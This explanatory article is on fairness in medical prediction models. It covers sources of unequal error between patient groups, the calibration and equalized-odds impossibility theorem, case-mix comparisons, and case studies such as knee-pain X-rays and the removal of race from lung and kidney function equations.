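If the true risk is p, the noise is p(1 − p), which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in Group B. The model bias there is (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01. Noise makes up 87% of the gap, but this does not mean that the model is close to the best possible, because a bias that is small in squared error can still have a large effect on decisions. Patients in Group B typically get a score of 20% when their risk is 30%, so a hospital using a threshold of 25% would usually miss them all.

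Chen and colleagues prove that the same kind of sum, with weighted terms, applies to sensitivity, false positive rate and the share of patients misclassified. Variance can even reduce these errors, because when the usual prediction for a patient is wrong, a model that happens to give the other prediction will be right.

A more flexible model can reduce high model bias. For example, a model with a single weight for a blood result cannot fit two groups in which the result means different things, however many records it is trained on. High variance requires data from more patients, especially from the group with the most scattered predictions. These remedies can conflict, because a flexible model needs more data. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of two groups, the error rose in both because each model had fewer patients to learn from.

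Reducing noise requires new measurements. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of chest X-rays in which models trained only on women still did worse in women than in men for some conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Breast tissue can obscure the chest on a frontal X-ray, so the images may contain less information about some women's lungs. Obesity similarly lowers the quality of abdominal ultrasound. Noise can also come from unrecorded causes of illness, such as changes in hormone levels, or from the many other illnesses of older patients.

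Training on more patients from a group therefore does not guarantee better predictions for that group. Predictions can also improve when the training data include fewer of the group's patients. In a study of Alzheimer's disease by some of the same researchers, replacing men with women in the training data slightly improved a model's performance in both sexes. Petersen and colleagues suggest that if a disease looks much the same in two groups but one group's data are less noisy, the model may learn more about both groups from the less noisy data.

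Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal error in both without new information or worse predictions. The best possible model has no model bias or variance, so the gap in error between the groups comes entirely from noise. To close it without new inputs, a developer has to make predictions worse for the group with less noise. In the table, Group A's error would have to rise from 0.09 to Group B's minimum of 0.21. This would mean giving Group A patients with a 10% risk a score of about 45%, without improving predictions for Group B. Petersen and colleagues call this "leveling down" and consider it particularly questionable in medicine.

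### Estimating the three parts

Noise is hard to measure directly because too few patients share the same values on hundreds of inputs to estimate how often such patients deteriorate. Chen and colleagues instead trained models on samples of increasing size n and fitted each group's error to the curve αn^(−β) + δ. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving δ, which is the noise plus any model bias that more data cannot remove.

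One study used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed different shares of high earners among men and women, and this gap fell by 40% when the training data grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. Extrapolating from this trend, the study estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Such estimates are uncertain because the term that shrinks with more data dominates the curve at the sample sizes people usually have.

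Comparing two models on the same patients avoids part of the problem, because the noise is the same for both models and cancels out. If a more flexible model has a smaller gap without predicting worse for either group, noise cannot fully explain the original gap.

A gap between groups can also arise by chance from the training sample. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on resampled records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. For nearly a quarter of the people tested, the models split about evenly, so the prediction depended on the choice of model. In most of the standard datasets for fairness research, the differences between groups were small once the researchers accounted for this arbitrariness. Gaps in clinical models may not be as sensitive to the training sample, but a hospital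 could check by retraining its model on resampled patient records.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that, with limited data, every training method produces unequal performance on at least one possible task, even if a perfectly accurate and fair rule exists for that task. This is a worst-case result, so a method built on correct assumptions about a particular disease can do better.

The clinical experiment by Chen and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. It used a logistic regression to predict death in hospital among 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital, based on the frequencies of 10,000 common words in the first 48 hours of notes. The model had an AUROC of 0.81. Its error differed among five ethnic groups, and neither death rates nor group size fully explained the differences. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates, although similar shares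 of them died (10.3% and 10.9%). White patients were by far the largest group but did not have the lowest error.

The researchers then used software to sort the content of the notes into 50 topics. For cancer, the error rate was 12% for Hispanic patients, 19% for White patients, 22% for Asian patients, 25% for Black patients and 30% for patients listed as "other". The learning curves suggested that data from more patients would not help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

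The range from 12% to 30% probably overstates the true differences. The researchers picked out cancer because it was among the topics with the widest spread, and the whole dataset had only 832 Hispanic and 583 Asian patients. The estimate of noise also depended on the method, which counted words and ignored their order. A current language model that reads whole sentences gets more information from the same notes, so some of what counted as noise in 2018 may now be predictable.

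### Equal calibration, unequal error rates

Suppose developers have removed all model bias and variance, and the best possible model gives every patient a score of 20% or 60%. The hospital flags patients who score above 50%. In Group A, half of the patients get each score. In Group B, 80% get the lower score and 20% get the higher score. The table shows 1,000 patients from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
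|---|---|---|
| Patients scored at 20% | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, deteriorate | 100 | 160 |
| Patients scored at 60% (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, deteriorate | 300 | 120 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

Sensitivity is 75% (300 of 400) in Group A and 43% (120 of 280) in Group B. The false positive rate is 33% (200 of 600) in Group A and 11% (80 of 720) in Group B. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so two patients with the same score have the same risk whichever group they belong to. Sensitivity is lower in Group B because a larger share of its deteriorating patients had only a 20% risk beforehand and deteriorated by chance.

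A formula connects these figures. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of patients with the condition whom the model misses. Correctly flagged patients make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the model wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged patients by the number without the condition gives

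FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The false positive rate is 0.40/0.60 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.75, or 33%, for Group A and 0.28/0.72 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.43, or 11%, for Group B. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless every flag is correct.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to have been rated high-risk than White defendants who did not. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct in both groups. Both claims were true. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, a score that met the developer's standard could not also meet ProPublica's.

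Equal calibration does not always produce equal PPV. If a model also gave scores of 90%, and most flagged patients in one group had that score, PPV would be higher in that group even with perfect calibration. The identity therefore does not settle whether a calibrated score could treat sick patients the same way in both groups and also treat healthy patients the same way in both groups.

### The impossibility theorem

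Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, settled that question. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Patients who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Patients who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among patients who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among patients who don't. The last two resemble equalized odds, but they compare average scores, so the result does not depend on a threshold.

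To prove this, let p be the share of patients who have the outcome, y their average score, and x the average score of the rest. If the scores are calibrated, the average score across all patients equals p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. This rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). In the example, p/(1 − p) is 0.67 in Group A and 0.39 in Group B. For x and y to be the same in both groups, 0.67(1 − y) must equal 0.39(1 − y), which is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0. Every patient with the outcome would then have a score of 100%, and every other patient a score of zero. The actual averages for patients who deteriorate are 50% in Group A and 37% in Group B.

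A model can meet all three conditions when base rates are equal, but a useful model may still fail to. Suppose Group C has the same 40% base rate as Group A but more informative tests, so that half of its patients score 10% and half score 70%. At the same threshold, sensitivity is 88% in Group C and 75% in Group A. A model that gave everyone in both groups a score of 40% would meet all three conditions, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

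Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for groups with similar base rates. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one condition to another, and the researchers say they did not intend to recommend one.

The hospital in the example could achieve equalized odds by giving up some good predictions. For example, it could flag only two thirds of the Group A patients who score 60%, chosen at random, and also flag one in eight of the Group B patients who score 20%. Sensitivity would then be 50% and the false positive rate 22% in both groups. But the hospital would find 340 of the 680 deteriorating patients instead of 420. It would ignore 167 people with a 60% risk while sending staff to 100 people with a 20%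 risk. Chen and colleagues consider such random corrections ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring severity.

### Four ways that groups can differ

Whether the best possible model meets a given standard of fairness depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked through four simple cases:

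- **Covariate shift:** The groups have different inputs, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk. One group might be older, for example, while age affects risk equally in both.
- **Outcome shift:** The groups have similar inputs, but the same inputs mean a different risk, because something that nobody recorded also affects the outcome.
- **Label shift:** The disease is more common in one group but produces the same signs in both.
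- **Presentation shift:** The disease is equally common in both groups but produces different signs.

The best possible model also depends on whether the patient's group is one of its inputs. The table shows when the model's accuracy is enough to ensure that it meets two standards. The second standard is a strong form of equalized odds that holds at every threshold.

| | Equal calibration, group not an input | Equal calibration, group an input | Equalized odds, group not an input | Equalized odds, group an input |
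|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

"No" means that accurate prediction does not guarantee that the standard is met, although it could be met by coincidence. In all four cases, the best possible model can perform better in one group than in the other.

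Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but has the same signs in both. A model without group as an input then misses the same share of sick patients in each group, but its scores are too high in the group where the disease is rarer. In the example from Paulus and Kent, the same test result means a 50% risk in one group and a 63% risk in the other. If the groups are the same size, a model without this input gives everyone with that result a risk of about 57%. Including the group corrects both scores, but if the hospital acts on scores of 55% or more, it will now flag nobody in the first group. Adding race or sex to improve calibration can therefore create a gap in sensitivity.

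Leaving the patient's group out of the inputs makes little difference when the other inputs reveal it. For instance, neural networks can identify sex and race from chest X-rays, so an image model may behave as if the group were one of its inputs. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the groups' other inputs barely overlap, the best possible model is calibrated in each group whether or not it has the group as an input.

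### Is the gap explained by case mix?

A hospital's case mix is the make-up of its patients, such as how many are old or severely ill. Pfohl and colleagues propose testing whether a gap results from differences in case mix. The evaluator chooses a characteristic to control for, such as the inputs, the outcome or the model's score, and weights each patient in the whole population by the probability that someone with the same value of that characteristic belongs to the group in question. This gives the weighted population the same mix of that characteristic as the group, and the evaluator then compares the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on the group.

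In the example with scores of 20% and 60%, sensitivity is 62% for the whole population and 43% for Group B. If the whole population is weighted so that 80% has the lower score, as in Group B, its sensitivity also falls to 43%, so the difference in score distributions explains the entire gap.

Suppose instead that the model underestimates risk in Group B, so that 30% of the group's patients with a score of 20% deteriorate. The group's sensitivity is now 33%, but the weighted population's is 36%. The remaining 3-point gap indicates a real fault in the model but understates it, because the comparison population includes Group B. If the evaluator weighted only Group A to match Group B, Group A's sensitivity would be 43%, 10 points higher than Group B's.

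Choosing what to control for requires some knowledge of how the groups differ. Controlling for the inputs explains a gap under covariate shift. Controlling for the outcome explains a gap under label shift if the model does not use the patient's group. Controlling for the score works whenever the model is the best possible one with the group as an input, and it amounts to testing whether calibration is equal across groups. When Pfohl and colleagues simulated these cases, the results generally matched the theory. In their tests on California census data, differences in inputs explained less of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted public health insurance than when it predicted income.

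*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example of why such a comparison is useful. The researchers examined APACHE IV, a score that predicts death among intensive care patients, in a public sample of American hospital data. The score had a noticeably higher AUROC for Black patients than for White patients. But when they compared the groups at equal death rates, accuracy was consistently lower for Black patients. The difference in accuracy they first observed came entirely from the groups' different death rates.

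The score distinguished patients who died from those who survived better among Black patients than among White patients, but its predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for Black patients and almost perfectly calibrated for White patients. The best possible model would not have this miscalibration, so this part of the gap was avoidable. Flores and colleagues treat the case as an illustration because only about 10% of the patients were Black and about 10% of all patients died.

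A weighted comparison can also miss a bad model. Suppose developers ignored all the medical information about Group B and gave every patient in it a score of 28%, the group's base rate. The score would be perfectly calibrated, and controlling for it would reveal no fault because nobody in Group A has that score. Yet the model would miss every deteriorating patient in Group B. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot always distinguish a poor fit from a gap that even the best possible model would have. A hospital that finds a gap "explained by case mix" should still check whether a better model would reduce it.

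### How unavoidable is the remaining gap?

Calling a gap unavoidable assumes that the model's inputs are fixed. In the example, 800 patients in Group B have a score of 20%. Suppose a new blood test divides them into 200 patients with a 65% risk and 600 with a 5% risk. The hospital would now flag 250 of the 280 Group B patients who deteriorate, raising sensitivity in that group from 43% to 89%, above Group A's unchanged 75%.

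Petersen and colleagues argue on these grounds that none of the causes they discuss makes a gap impossible to close, and that most medical applications could reach equal performance. They cite skin disease models whose gap between skin colours shrank considerably after further training on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Their claim is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it concerns overall measures such as AUROC and leaves out sensitivity and false positive rates. It is still optimistic, because someone has to find a measurement that improves predictions for the patients the model serves worse, and a hospital has to be able to afford it for all of them. New information can also widen a gap, as laboratory results did for emergency patients who had not been tested.

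The size of the gap also depends on the threshold and the measure. At any threshold between 20% and 60%, the original example has a gap in sensitivity of 32 percentage points. At 15%, the hospital would flag everyone, so the gap would disappear, but there would be no reason to use the model. Group B has a lower AUROC than Group A (0.66 compared with 0.71) and, at the original threshold, lower sensitivity. At that same threshold, however, the model classifies 76% of Group B correctly and only 70% of Group A, and PPV is the same in both groups. Two reviewers could therefore cite correct figures and still disagree about which group the best possible model serves worse.

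Noise is not necessarily a fact of biology. Pulse oximeter readings varied more widely around the true value in Black veterans than in White veterans. For a model that has only the reading, the extra variation is noise, and no amount of training will remove it. A better oximeter might. (Whether a gap with such a cause is unjust is a separate question.)

Adding the patient's group to the model can correct only part of this problem. When Zink and colleagues added race to a model that relied on patchy records of family history, its predictions improved and Black participants made up a larger share of those classified as high-risk. The model could adjust for the average effect of poor records but could not recover the information missing from each patient's record.

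Measurement error can produce unequal results even when it is equally large for every patient. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved this for linear regression with unlimited data. Suppose true blood pressure averages 120 in one group and 140 in another group of the same size, with a standard deviation of 10 within each. A cuff adds random error, also with a standard deviation of 10, to everyone's reading. The best straight-line estimate of true pressure moves each reading a third of the way towards the overall average of 130, which is sensible for the population as a whole because extreme readings are often partly due to chance. But the estimates average 123.3 in the first group and 136.7 in the second, so they are systematically too high for the first and too low for the second. Giving the model the patient's group would remove this systematic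 error, though individual estimates would still be imprecise.

These results all assume the labels are correct, so the best possible model of a biased label is also biased. If instead a tenth of one group's test labels are wrong at random, a model that is right about every patient in that group will appear to be wrong about a tenth of them. A hospital could mistake these apparent errors for noise and spend money on new measurements when it needs better labels.

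Accurate labels can also mislead, because treatment changes outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* points out that a model can appear to overestimate risk in a group that receives effective treatment. Suppose that 40% of patients in each of two groups would deteriorate without treatment, and the model predicts this correctly. If staff treat only one group and halve its risk, 20% of those patients deteriorate, and the model's predictions for them appear 20 percentage points too high. A hospital that lowered the scores to match might then stop treating the patients whom treatment was protecting. The framework instead compares scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment, which requires assumptions that no one can confirm from the records alone.

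The patients in the data may also differ from those the model will be used for. Pfohl and colleagues found that the best possible model remains calibrated in the wider population if a patient's chance of being in the data depends only on the model's inputs. If that chance also depends on the outcome, as it would if people came to hospital only when seriously ill, the model can be the best possible one for the hospital's records but systematically wrong for everyone else.

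## Which learned differences reflect injustice?

A model can correctly predict that one group of patients is more likely to die than another, whether the cause is old age, polluted air or a badly run hospital, because it only needs an input that correlates with the deaths. Even the best possible model would not reveal which cause was responsible, so judging whether the difference is unjust requires finding out how it arose. Public health researchers have two main tests for making that judgment.

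### Two tests for an unjust difference

Margaret Whitehead's *The concepts and principles of equity and health* (1992) defines a health inequity as a difference in health that is avoidable, unnecessary and unfair. One example is how children's life expectancy varies with their parents' social class.

Braveman (2006), in *Health Disparities and Health Equity*, praises this definition for its clarity but objects that Whitehead explains "avoidable" and "unfair" only through examples, which leaves both words open to interpretation. Braveman's own test asks whether a socially disadvantaged group systematically has worse health, or greater risks to health, than a more advantaged group. Social advantage means a higher position in a hierarchy of wealth, power or prestige. (Braveman uses "disparity" only for differences that meet this test.)

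Braveman's test is easier to apply because an evaluator only has to know which group is disadvantaged and which is less healthy, not why. If two towns are socially alike and one has more cancer, the difference may be worrying, but it doesn't count as an injustice under it.

The tests can disagree about differences between age groups. People of 80 are less healthy than people of 20, and a World Health Organization (WHO) initiative that Braveman describes listed age among the characteristics that reflect social advantage. Taken literally, Braveman's test would count this gap as unjust wherever old people have low status, while Whitehead's would not, since nobody can avoid ageing. A later definition by Braveman and colleagues, quoted in *Green Space and Health Equity*, avoids this problem by requiring the difference to be "plausibly avoidable", though it still does not require proof that an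 injustice caused the difference.

Both tests compare social groups, but inequality can also be measured between individuals. The WHO's leaders adopted that approach around 1999, and new leaders dropped it in 2003. Critics objected that it removed ethical considerations from the measurement. If half the people in each of two countries die at 60 and half at 80, a measure based on individuals gives both countries the same result, even if the early deaths are random in one country and all among the poor in the other.

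Whether a difference is avoidable depends on what people are able to do. A WHO commission, quoted in *Health promotion, the social determinants of health, and urban health*, held that systematic differences in health that reasonable action could avoid "are, quite simply, unfair". Pot and colleagues argue that a difference in health can be unjust because it may have an unjust social cause or because society fails to address it when it could. If someone breaks a leg playing football, the injury is bad luck, but leaving it untreated is unjust. They also count disrespect as an injustice, for instance when clinicians treat overweight patients as morally deficient. A comparison of health outcomes could easily miss such disrespect.

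### Four patterns that a model can learn

| Source of the difference | Example | Is the prediction true? | Is the cause unjust? | A just use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly biology | Older patients die more often | Yes | No | Judge risks and benefits by age, but don't withhold treatment that works |
| Living conditions | Children near a busy road have more asthma attacks | Yes | Usually | Send more care there and reduce the pollution |
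| Unequal care | Patients die more often where doctors find cancer late | Yes, while care stays the same | Yes | Find the failure in care and correct it |
| A wrong medical standard | A test calls damaged lungs normal in one group | No, though it may match the records | Sometimes, and keeping the standard once the fault is known is unjust | Replace the standard and reassess patients |

Knowing that a difference has a biological cause is not enough to decide how a hospital may use the prediction. Pot and colleagues point out that if older patients die more often partly because they get worse care, that part of the gap is an inequity. A model given only age and deaths would combine the effects of biology and worse care in a single weight.

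The asthma example meets both tests. *Green Space and Health Equity* cites decades of research showing that poor people and racial minorities live disproportionately close to refineries, landfills and heavy traffic. Removing the neighbourhood from the model's inputs because it reflects an injustice would not reduce the pollution, and it would lead a clinic using the model to underestimate the risk of the children who most needed its help. The same accurate score would be unjust if an insurer used it to charge their parents more.

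Unequal care is harder to recognise, because its effects look like facts about the patient. Pot and colleagues cite a study of breast screening in which radiologists were less likely to detect cancers in women from ethnic minorities or with low incomes. A model trained on later records might learn that these women survive for less time. A doctor who attributed this to their tumours might expect less from treatment, whereas a hospital that attributed it to its radiologists would have the images read again.

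A diagnostic standard can be wrong because people mistook the cause of a real difference between groups. Doctors diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin in the blood falls below a cut-off, and some guidance used to set that cut-off by race. AAFP's *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor* (2026) reports that some analyses found no significant racial differences after adjusting for diet and socioeconomic status. If poor diet lowers a group's average haemoglobin, a lower cut-off for that group leads doctors to tell poorly nourished patients that they are well. A model trained on those diagnoses would repeat the mistake.

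Real cases rarely fit one row of the table. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues accept in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer* that some differences are biological and belong in a model, while others reflect prejudice or poor access to care. But they argue that the causes often combine, and that it is difficult to say which part of any particular prediction is fair.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

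Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease in which the joint deteriorates, report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that radiologists' grades don't capture. The standard scale, the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4, and its developers based it on White British patients decades ago. The cause of the pain affects treatment, because surgery can help with a damaged joint but not with stress.

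In 2021 five researchers, including Obermeyer, reported an attempt to separate the two explanations. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have missed whatever the grades missed, so the team trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, on a scale from 0 (worst pain) to 100. The network's only input was the X-ray. During training it also predicted the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record, to steer it towards medically meaningful signs. The researchers trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

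The gap in pain between Black patients and the rest, almost all of whom were White, was 10.6 points. It fell to 9.7 among patients with the same severity as measured by the radiologist's grade, and to 6.1 when severity was measured by the network's prediction.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share explained by the grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
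| Income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| No college degree and others | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The 43% has an uncertainty range of 33% to 56%, well above the 3% to 16% for the radiologist's grade. The researchers conclude that much of the extra pain comes from something in the knee that the usual grades don't measure.

One objection is that neural networks can recognise race from X-rays, so a network could appear to explain the racial gap in pain without finding any damage, by recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them. The researchers answer that their network also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race. This shows that it had learned something besides race, but race may still have contributed to its predictions.

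A further experiment is more informative because the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn to associate being Black with pain. The network still explained roughly 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers credit the improvement to diversity, which would make sense if some kinds of damage are more common in Black patients' knees, but part of it could also come from the network learning to recognise race.

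Networks can also learn other shortcuts. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an experiment that used the same collection of X-rays to train models to "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, though nothing in a knee could reveal either. The pain researchers looked for such shortcuts, including differences between recruitment sites and in patients' weight, and found no evidence of them. But they could not say which features of the knee their network used, and until someone can, a shortcut cannot be ruled out.

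The network was also poor at predicting any one person's pain, accounting for 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. This matters less for comparing groups than for advising a patient. All the results come from one research study. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of models for a related task, notes that about 79% of the Initiative's participants were White and that its imaging was more standardised than a normal hospital's. The models in the review did consistently worse when researchers tested them on other data.

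If surgeons considered patients for surgery when they had both severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. Using the network's measure instead of the grade would raise this to 22%. The researchers kept the total number of knees classed as severe the same, so some knees that are now classed as severe would no longer be. They did not observe how surgeons decide, and they had no trial showing that patients chosen this way would benefit. Still, the Black patients in the data had 0.78 times the odds of having had knee surgery and 2.17 times the odds of taking opioids, as one would expect if doctors were treating their pain but not its cause.

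Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, consider the separate worry that models trained on diverse data may perform better for disadvantaged patients than for advantaged ones, which would be unfair by the standard of equal performance. This objection has little force in the knee study, because the network predicted pain better than the grade did within each group.

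More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen Comment on a Study Using A.I* points to psychological and social factors, including the stress that racism causes. The two original explanations may both be partly right. If so, Black patients need both a better measure of damage and better living conditions.

### How an observed average became a norm

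The longest dispute over a medical standard of this kind concerns lung function. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Its software compares the result with the average for healthy people of the same sex, age and height. For decades, the comparison also included race because, according to Harvard Public Health, Black people had smaller lungs on average and did worse on the test.

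*Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the practice in the United States to a 1974 study of 244 symptom-free men who had worked with asbestos. Healthy Black men in the study had lower average lung measurements than healthy White men, but the study found no racial difference in the breathing capacity the men needed to reach a given level of exercise. This suggests that a given loss of capacity limits Black and White workers equally, so there was no reason to judge their fitness for work on separate scales.

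The lower average had more influence. The 1974 researchers acknowledged that social or economic causes might have contributed but thought these "may be unimportant" because other studies had found the difference so consistently. This argument is weak because poverty and bad air could produce an equally consistent difference. In 1984 the American Medical Association (AMA) added a fixed adjustment for Black people to its guide for rating impairment, and the American Thoracic Society recommended one in 1986.

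A norm is supposed to describe healthy people, but a group's average includes any damage its members have suffered. If worse air has damaged a group's lungs since childhood, a norm based on the group's average lung function will treat that damage as healthy.

In an invented example, the norm for a certain age, sex and height is 4.0 litres for White patients and 3.4 litres for Black patients. A single norm for everyone is 3.7 litres. A patient below 80% of the norm counts as impaired.

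| | Measured | Judged by race-specific norm | Judged by single norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 2.9 litres | 85%, normal | 78%, impaired |
| White patient | 3.1 litres | 78%, impaired | 84%, normal |

Under the race-specific norms, the patient with better lung function gets compensation. Khazanchi and colleagues describe a 1990s case in Baltimore in which Black workers at an Owens Corning asbestos plant wanted to join a lawsuit over damage to their lungs. Relying on the medical guidelines, the company's lawyers argued that the workers did not meet the criteria for impairment in Black people. The judge rejected the argument in 1999.

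### What removing race changed

Scientific American reports that the American and European societies for lung medicine stated in 2021 that adjusting for race was not appropriate, and that a research group published a race-neutral equation the next year. Diao and colleagues then used data from more than 300,000 people in the United States and Britain to estimate what would happen if the whole United States switched to the new equation.

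The switch to race-neutral lung function testing would not alter anyone's lungs, but according to Epocrates it could change impairment ratings for 8.16 million people, eligibility for certain jobs for 2.28 million, and the severity grade of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for 2.05 million. Classifications of one type of breathing impairment would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Annual disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. According to Harvard Medical School's *New analysis estimates the effects of race-neutral lung function testing*, the findings suggest that the old adjustment made worse lung function look normal in Black patients.

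Evidence is mixed on which equation better predicts illness. Diao's team found the two about equally accurate for respiratory disease, while Khazanchi and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which the race-neutral equation better predicts symptoms and hospital admissions. Even equal accuracy counts against the old equation, because the main medical reason for including race was to make the test more accurate.

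The change leaves some people worse off, including some Black patients. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated* explains that if the new equation classes a Black worker as impaired, the worker may gain access to disability benefits, more tests and referral for a transplant, but may also become ineligible for certain jobs. Some White patients could have their benefits reduced or stopped.

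Khazanchi and colleagues reply that the old ratings were no more correct than the new ones, and suggest phasing in the change to soften the losses. They also want institutions to encourage people whom the old equation underrated to seek a new rating. More fundamentally, they argue that a breathing test is a poor guide to whether someone can do a particular job, whichever equation is used to interpret it. The usual cut-offs, which are percentages of the norm, also label too many women and older people abnormal, and removing race from the equation would not correct that.

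Equations for estimating kidney function have a similar history. Higher creatinine normally indicates weaker kidneys, but in the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The equations therefore raised the estimate for every Black patient. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) puts the increase at about 16% to 21%.

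Suppose a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, and their kidney function is falling by 2 points a year. If the equation adds 16%, the estimate will not reach 20 until the unadjusted figure is 17.2, about 17 months later. If it adds 21%, the delay is about 21 months. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. Consumer Reports cites a study of more than 56,000 patients in the Boston area, in which removing the adjustment would have reclassified a third of the Black patients to a more severe stage of kidney disease.

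Specialists introduced an equation without race in 2021. The national transplant network then required transplant centres to use race-neutral estimates and to credit affected Black patients with the waiting time they had lost. Oza reports that this helped more of them get access to transplants. The supply of kidneys did not grow, so other patients will have waited longer. This disadvantages them, but they had been ahead partly because of the faulty estimates.

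For patients who are not close to needing a transplant, a new estimate of kidney function may change little. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* cites "Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough", a paper on the removal of race from the kidney equation. A lower estimate helps only if a doctor acts on it and the patient can get to a specialist. An estimate that is too low could also do harm, because the doctor may reduce the dose of a drug that the patient's kidneys could have handled.

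### Where the specialties stand

In November 2026, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* reported that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools. The lung societies are among them. According to AAFP, the WHO and the American associations of paediatricians and obstetricians now recommend against race-adjusted cut-offs for anaemia. HMP Global Learning Network's *Race-Free eGFR Formula Could Improve Care* reports that in June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and American pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates of kidney function in medication decisions too.

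Practice is less consistent than policy. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes health systems' adoption of the new kidney equation as uneven. The AMA's panel agreed in July 2024 to recommend race-neutral lung equations, but a year later the AMA's current guide still recommended the old ones. Most American states use some edition of that guide to decide compensation for injured workers.

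Heart disease shows why removing race cannot be a rule for every model. The older American risk calculator estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for others with the same test results. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warned that this could lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. Including race made these patients look sicker and brought them more treatment, whereas in the lung and kidney equations it made patients look healthier and could deny them treatment. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion article by a doctor, welcomes the change in March 2026 that made PREVENT, a race-free calculator, the standard. Black patients may or may not gain from this change, depending on whether the extra statins were preventing heart attacks.

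AJMC's *Study Examines the Role of Race in Disease Risk Models* describes research on heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer that gives some support to both sides. Models that included race were better calibrated across racial groups, but this improved clinical decisions less than the researchers had expected, possibly because a more accurate score changes the decision only for patients near the threshold.

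Paulus and Kent describe two principles in American discrimination law that help explain the dispute. Anticlassification aims to stop decision-makers from treating individuals unfairly because of their group, while antisubordination aims to end inequality of status between groups. A strict believer in anticlassification will want race removed from every equation, including the colorectal cancer model, where it corrected for poor records of family history. Those who care more about antisubordination will ask which equation leaves Black patients better off, and may want race removed from the lung test but kept in the cancer model. The second approach fits the medical evidence better, but it requires a separate study of each tool.

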